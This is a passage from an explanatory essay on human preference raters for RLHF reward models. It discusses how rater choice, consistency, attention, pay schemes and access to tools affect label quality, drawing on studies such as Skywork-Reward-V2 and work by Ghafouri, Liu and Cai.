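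The difference could also be too small to detect in a single training run. When Wu randomly swapped a tenth of the labels in HH-RLHF, the reward model lost less than one percentage point of accuracy. If experts and crowdworkers in MultiPref differ by only a few points more than chance, and their disagreements follow no pattern, replacing one group with the other might change accuracy even less. Researchers would need to repeat training many times, and they should look separately at technical questions, where a mistake shared by crowdworkers would do the most harm.

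## What changes when raters are paid and assigned

Scientists and Stack Overflow users mostly choose what to work on, so studies of them measure the effects of choice along with the effects of skill. Paid raters have much less choice, because the company usually decides which comparisons they see, and it pays them to answer whether or not they have anything to contribute.

### How choice produces an elite

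Volunteers decide how much to do. A few get absorbed and most leave after a post or two, so a few people do a large share of the work even if everyone is equally skilled. A quota prevents this, because if every rater has to label 200 comparisons, the top tenth of raters can supply only a tenth of the labels. Open piecework, in which people earn a fee per item and take as many items as they like, still allows it, which probably helps explain how about 20 crowdworkers supplied most of Anthropic's early data. But prolific pieceworkers may just be fast, whereas volunteers who do a lot presumably like the subject.

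Volunteers also choose questions they can handle. Suppose novices have a reliability of 0.60 on all comparisons, while an expert has 0.90 in her own field, which covers a fifth of the comparisons, and 0.60 elsewhere. If she labels only her own field, each of her labels is worth 16 times as much as a novice's, by the (2p − 1)² formula. If the company assigns comparisons at random, her overall reliability is 0.66 and her labels are worth about 2.6 times as much as a novice's on average. In a pool of ten such experts and ninety novices who all do equal work, random assignment lowers the experts' share of the value from 64 to 22 percent.

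Novices also lose the option to skip questions they know little about, such as one on tax law. They now have to pick a response, so the experts' share may fall by less than this.

Developers can restore some of this choice by sending comparisons to people who know the subject, as NVIDIA did with its four pools. But a chemist in a pool as broad as STEM can still get a question about astronomy. Developers can also let raters skip. According to *Skywork-Reward-V2*, the team discarded a pair if an annotator could not tell which response was better, so nobody else got to try it. On a forum, a question that one person skips stays open for somebody who knows the answer.

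Success also makes volunteers more visible. A well-known scientist attracts readers and funding, and a forum user with a high reputation may attract votes. A rater's reputation has little effect on how their preference labels are used, because ordinary reward-model training ignores who gave a label. But managers can still turn early success into an advantage by giving more work to raters who did well at the start. Anthropic did something like this when it kept working with crowdworkers whose conversations it liked. If managers judge from a small sample of work, some of the raters they favour will have been lucky.

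Finally, volunteers who do badly can easily lose interest and leave. A paid rater who does badly has a reason to stay while the pay continues, and the best raters may be the ones who leave, because they have better offers. The company therefore has to remove poor raters itself. Suppose a pool has ten experts with a reliability of 0.90, sixty raters at 0.70 and thirty at 0.55. The experts supply 39 percent of the value. If the company replaces the thirty weakest raters with people at 0.70, the experts' share falls to 31 percent. Such screening makes a pool more equal, although real screening tests miss some poor raters and reject some good ones.

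### Answers without opinions

A forum user with no opinion can stay silent, but an assigned rater has to answer. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri and colleagues connect this to an old problem in survey research. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that on several issues, people's answers to the same question at different times were only weakly related. Many respondents apparently had no stable opinion but answered anyway.

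Ghafouri and colleagues looked for the same thing in PRISM, whose participants scored chatbot responses on a 100-point scale. One participant scored the same polite reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers examined 44 cases in which someone had scored an identical response at least 15 points apart. They judged that in 25 of these the person had no opinion, mostly because the exchange was a greeting or a simple fact. In another 14, they thought the person had formed an opinion on the spot from whatever came to mind. For example, one person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and then 54, and may have found it balanced the first time and evasive the second. The researchers inferred these categories from the exchanges and scores, since nobody asked the participants what they were thinking.

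Random labels on greetings may do little damage. If two replies to "Hello" are equally good, a reward model should score them equally, and random labels will teach it to do that. The developer has only wasted some money. Raters with no opinion do more damage if they choose by something easy to notice, such as wording or length, because their labels then share a pattern that the reward model can learn.

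Some evidence of this comes from PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful requests to an AI were, from 0 to 100. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. Across three pairs of requests that Ghafouri and colleagues considered equivalent, 16.7 percent of the raters' paired scores differed by more than 30 points. However, the average scores for the two reactor requests differed by 15 points, so raters in general may have seen a difference that the researchers did not.

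To measure each rater's inconsistency, the researchers sorted the requests into themes, such as self-harm and privacy. They calculated the variance of a rater's scores within a theme and divided it by the average variance of random sets of the same number of scores from that rater. Suppose someone's scores for privacy requests have a variance of 450 and the random sets average 900. The ratio is 0.5, so this person scores privacy requests fairly similarly. A ratio of 1 means the rater's scores vary as much within a theme as in general, which the researchers take as a sign of weak or absent opinions.

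The less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower than the more consistent half did. Ghafouri and colleagues then simulated small panels by repeatedly drawing five raters for each request and taking a majority vote on whether its harm score was above or below 50. They report that removing the inconsistent raters reversed the majority vote for 18.6 percent of requests.

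According to an appendix, the verdict flipped on 17 requests when only the more consistent half of the raters voted, and on 11 when only the less consistent half did. Either change to the pool therefore flips a fair number of verdicts, and some of these are probably close cases that any change would flip.

The measure may also penalise good judgement. A rater who carefully separates trivial privacy requests from serious ones will give widely varying scores within the theme, and so have a high ratio. One who gives 100 to anything on a worrying subject will have a low ratio. This could also explain why the "consistent" raters found more harm. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting raters this way would improve a reward model.

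Inconsistency varied smoothly from person to person, with no separate group of bad raters, which doesn't suggest an elite of raters with firm opinions. Education, age, income and political views explained almost none of the variation, so a developer could not avoid the problem by hiring graduates. A cheap alternative is to show raters some items twice. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5 percent of the items in a $5,000 project would cost $250.

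### Attention and pay

Raters may also have an opinion but not bother to form it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model this with a single number, η (eta), which is the probability that a rater attends to any given comparison. An attentive rater answers like a randomly chosen member of the population, so if a share q of people prefer response A, the rater picks A with probability q. An inattentive rater flips a coin. The overall probability of picking A is therefore

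P(A) = ηq + (1 − η)/2 = 1/2 + η(q − 1/2)

If 80 percent of people prefer A and a rater attends half the time, the rater picks A 65 percent of the time.

A pool can appear to have an elite because most of its raters are inattentive. When comparisons have right answers, a rater's edge over guessing is proportional to the share of comparisons they attend to. Suppose ordinary raters would be right 80 percent of the time, an edge of 0.6, if they attended to everything. If they attend half the time, their edge is 0.3 and their reliability is 0.65, the figure used for the ordinary raters in the earlier pool of 100. The ten experts in that pool, at 0.90, supplied 44 percent of the value. If the company got the other ninety to attend to every comparison, the experts' share would fall to 16 percent and the pool's total value would rise from 14.5 to 38.8 units, without anyone learning anything new.

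The company cannot see η, so it has to estimate it, usually by having an expert label some of the same comparisons and counting how often the rater agrees. This works well only if the answers are clear. Suppose 70 percent of people prefer one response, and the expert picks it with probability 0.70. A fully attentive rater will agree with the expert 58 percent of the time, and one who guesses will agree 50 percent. Liu and colleagues calculate that on three of four preference datasets, even an ideal test would need between 100 and 500 checks per rater. That makes little sense for someone who labels 1,000 comparisons a week, because the company could pay the expert to do the labelling instead.

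They recommend giving raters some comparisons twice and counting how often the answers match. An inattentive rater will match half the time. An attentive one should nearly always match, even on questions of taste, because each rater's answers are checked only against their own. Liu and colleagues assume in their main simulations of pay that attentive raters repeat 99 percent of their answers. At that rate, about 50 repeated comparisons can distinguish a rater who always pays attention from one who does so 80 percent of the time, with a 5 percent risk of error in each direction. With the expert in the example above, making that distinction would take about 10,000 checks.

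But 99 percent is optimistic. When people in the study rejudged responses to their own ChatGPT questions after three days, they made the same choice only 68 percent of the time. If attentive raters are normally that inconsistent, the repeat test needs about 1,900 comparisons rather than 50. Repeats also can't detect a rater who always picks the longer response without reading either one, because that rater's choices will match perfectly.

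A company that can estimate raters' attention can also pay for it, and many would find a bonus simplest. Suppose a company repeats 50 comparisons and pays a bonus for at least 45 matches, and that attentive answers always match. A rater who is attentive 60 percent of the time has about a 5 percent chance of earning the bonus. The chance rises to 62 percent at 80 percent attention and 96 percent at 90 percent attention. A rater at 90 percent therefore has little reason to improve, and one at 60 percent may decide that the bonus is out of reach. If the company instead pays a fixed amount for each match, the same improvement earns every rater the same amount.

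Liu and colleagues prove a version of this for raters who dislike risk. They measure how far the company falls short of what it could achieve if it saw attention directly. With n checks, this shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/n under payment per match, but only in proportion to 1/√(n log n) under a bonus. When n is large, four times as many checks cut the shortfall to a quarter under payment per match and to a little less than half under a bonus. The rates differ because raters who dislike risk want compensation for pay that depends partly on chance, and averaging over more checks reduces the role of chance faster in payment per match than in an all-or-nothing bonus.

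These results come from theory and from simulations on existing datasets. Liu and colleagues did not pay raters under different contracts. Raters could respond in ways the model leaves out, most obviously by following a simple rule such as "pick the longer one", which would earn the full payment for consistency with almost no effort. Mixing in a few comparisons where the longer response is clearly wrong would catch raters who follow that rule.

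### Guidance and tools

Paying attention doesn't help much if a rater lacks the facts. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports an experiment on the extent to which better working conditions can make up for missing knowledge. The same annotators labelled three similar batches of comparisons under different conditions, and the researchers measured how much each batch improved an existing reward model.

| What annotators had | Average benchmark score | Gain |
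|---|---|---|
| No new labels (starting reward model) | 71.0 | |
| The conversation and the two responses | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| The same, plus guidance | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| The same, plus guidance, search engines and AI assistants | 74.2 | 3.2 |

AI models wrote separate guidance for each comparison. It described the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, what qualities a good response should have and how to judge between the two responses. Under the full procedure, annotators had to check facts with a search engine, and they used an AI model to run code and see whether it worked. They made the final decision themselves and could not simply copy an AI model's verdict.

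The smaller gains may be noise. Before the annotators started, the researchers trained a reward model on each batch and found that the scores already differed by up to 0.6 points. The gain of 0.4 from bare labelling is within that range, and the additional 0.7 from guidance is barely outside it. The gain of 3.2 is much too large to be noise of this kind, but it could include some practice effect if the annotators did the full-procedure batch last.

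The gain might also reflect the AI assistants' judgement more than the annotators'. A related test counts against this, since a group of AI models that filtered the data without human help improved the reward model by only 0.1 points. But the models the developers used in the early stages included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and current models would probably do much better alone. The benchmarks also include many questions with checkable answers, where search engines and running code help most, so the experiment provides little evidence about how much tools would help with something like a poem.

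Even so, the same people's labels were far more useful when they could look things up. Some apparent expertise can therefore come from the design of the task. A layperson with a reliable reference book may notice a wrong drug dose that a doctor would recognize from memory. Companies may also give experts more time, better instructions and more freedom to do research than crowdworkers. A comparison between the groups would then attribute to expertise an advantage that comes partly from working conditions.

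Tools don't replace all expertise. The Skywork developers found that people outside the relevant field could not easily judge some prompts, and concluded that AI models with tools were the only practical option unless they paid for experts. Guidance also narrows what raters contribute. The developers acknowledge that telling annotators which qualities to look for makes labels more consistent but may miss minority preferences. In Coyne's terms, the annotators move towards extending somebody else's judgement, which in this case was first drafted by an AI model.

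The experiment had no expert group, so it can't show how much tools would narrow the gap between experts and ordinary raters. To find out, researchers would need both groups to label the same comparisons twice, once with tools and once without. If ordinary raters with tools matched experts without them, a developer could compare the price of giving raters a search engine with the price of hiring specialists.

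### Users who write their own prompts

Chatbot users who rate responses keep much of a volunteer's freedom. ChatGPT sometimes shows people two responses to their own question and asks which they prefer. These users chose the subject and know what they meant by the question, but nobody pays them to compare the responses carefully. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose a way to estimate which users are careful.

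Test questions and repeated comparisons don't work here, because the company doesn't control what people ask. Cai and Li instead take the two responses from models of different strength. An attentive user should prefer the stronger model's response more often than not, while a careless one will pick each about equally often. If attentive people prefer the stronger model's response in a share μ of comparisons, a user who pays attention a fraction η of the time picks it with probability 1/2 + η(μ − 1/2). If μ is 0.74, a fully attentive user picks the stronger model about 37 times in 50 comparisons, and one who pays attention a fifth of the time picks it about 27 times.

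The method alternates between estimating how attention varies across all users and estimating each user's attention from their choices. It needs outside information about μ because the same choices can fit different levels of attention. A user who always pays attention and prefers the stronger model 60 percent of the time makes the same pattern of choices as one who pays attention a fifth of the time when the stronger model is always better. Cai and Li suggest that engineers or language experts could label a few tens of comparisons to estimate μ. A little expert work would then help the company use a very large number of ordinary labels.

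Cai and Li tested this on 400 simulated users who gave 50 labels each. A reward model made the choices for attentive users, and inattentive choices were random. They estimated each user's attention, dropped the 20 percent of users with the lowest estimates, and trained a language model on the remaining labels. In four tests, the trained model's win rate against the original model was one to six percentage points higher than with training on all the labels.

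The value formula fits that result. In one of the simulated populations, four-fifths of the users were attentive 98 percent of the time and the rest 20 percent of the time. If all labels count equally, 100 such users supply about 68 units of value, and the attentive 80 alone supply about 77. But 80 percent of users is far more than a small elite. A stricter cut-off worked better when more of the users were careless. When both responses came from the same model, filtering did not improve the win rate, because careful and careless users were indistinguishable.

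The simulation leaves out two important features of real use. Cai and Li assigned prompts to the users at random, so no one had the advantage of judging answers to their own question. Every user also gave the same number of labels, so the results can't show whether a few enthusiasts would dominate.

If real users choose their own prompts, the method's estimates could also be wrong, because its main version assumes that μ is the same for everyone. Suppose someone asks only simple questions that both models answer well, so even a careful reader would prefer the stronger model just 55 percent of the time. With μ set at 0.74, the method would estimate this person's attention at about 0.2, even if they read every word. Cai and Li suggest grouping similar users or accounting for the prompts. Without such a correction, a company might drop careful people because they ask easy questions.

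### What carries over from the older studies

The older figures on volume don't carry over to paid raters, because a company can use quotas to prevent a few people from doing most of the work, or make that pattern return by paying per item. Either way, the amount of work each person does is poor evidence of who the best raters are.

We also can't safely apply to raters the finding that occasional contributors are nearly as good as regular ones, because it depends on people being free to stay silent. This weakens the Ortega case, particularly for paid pools. The Ortega case may still hold for chatbot users, who at least choose the subject, though they can't easily avoid choosing between two responses they don't care about.

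Citation studies are the hardest to apply to preference labeling, because raters don't build on each other's labels. The Coles' argument about replaceability does apply, probably more strongly than it did in physics. If guidance and tools can raise the value of the same person's labels as much as the Skywork experiment suggests, many people could do a given rater's work, including some who would do it poorly without help.

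Lasting differences in skill probably exist among raters too. On Server Fault, some of the apparent differences may have arisen because people chose which questions to answer. A company that assigns the work can rule this out by giving every rater the same hundred comparisons with known answers, under the same conditions and for the same pay.
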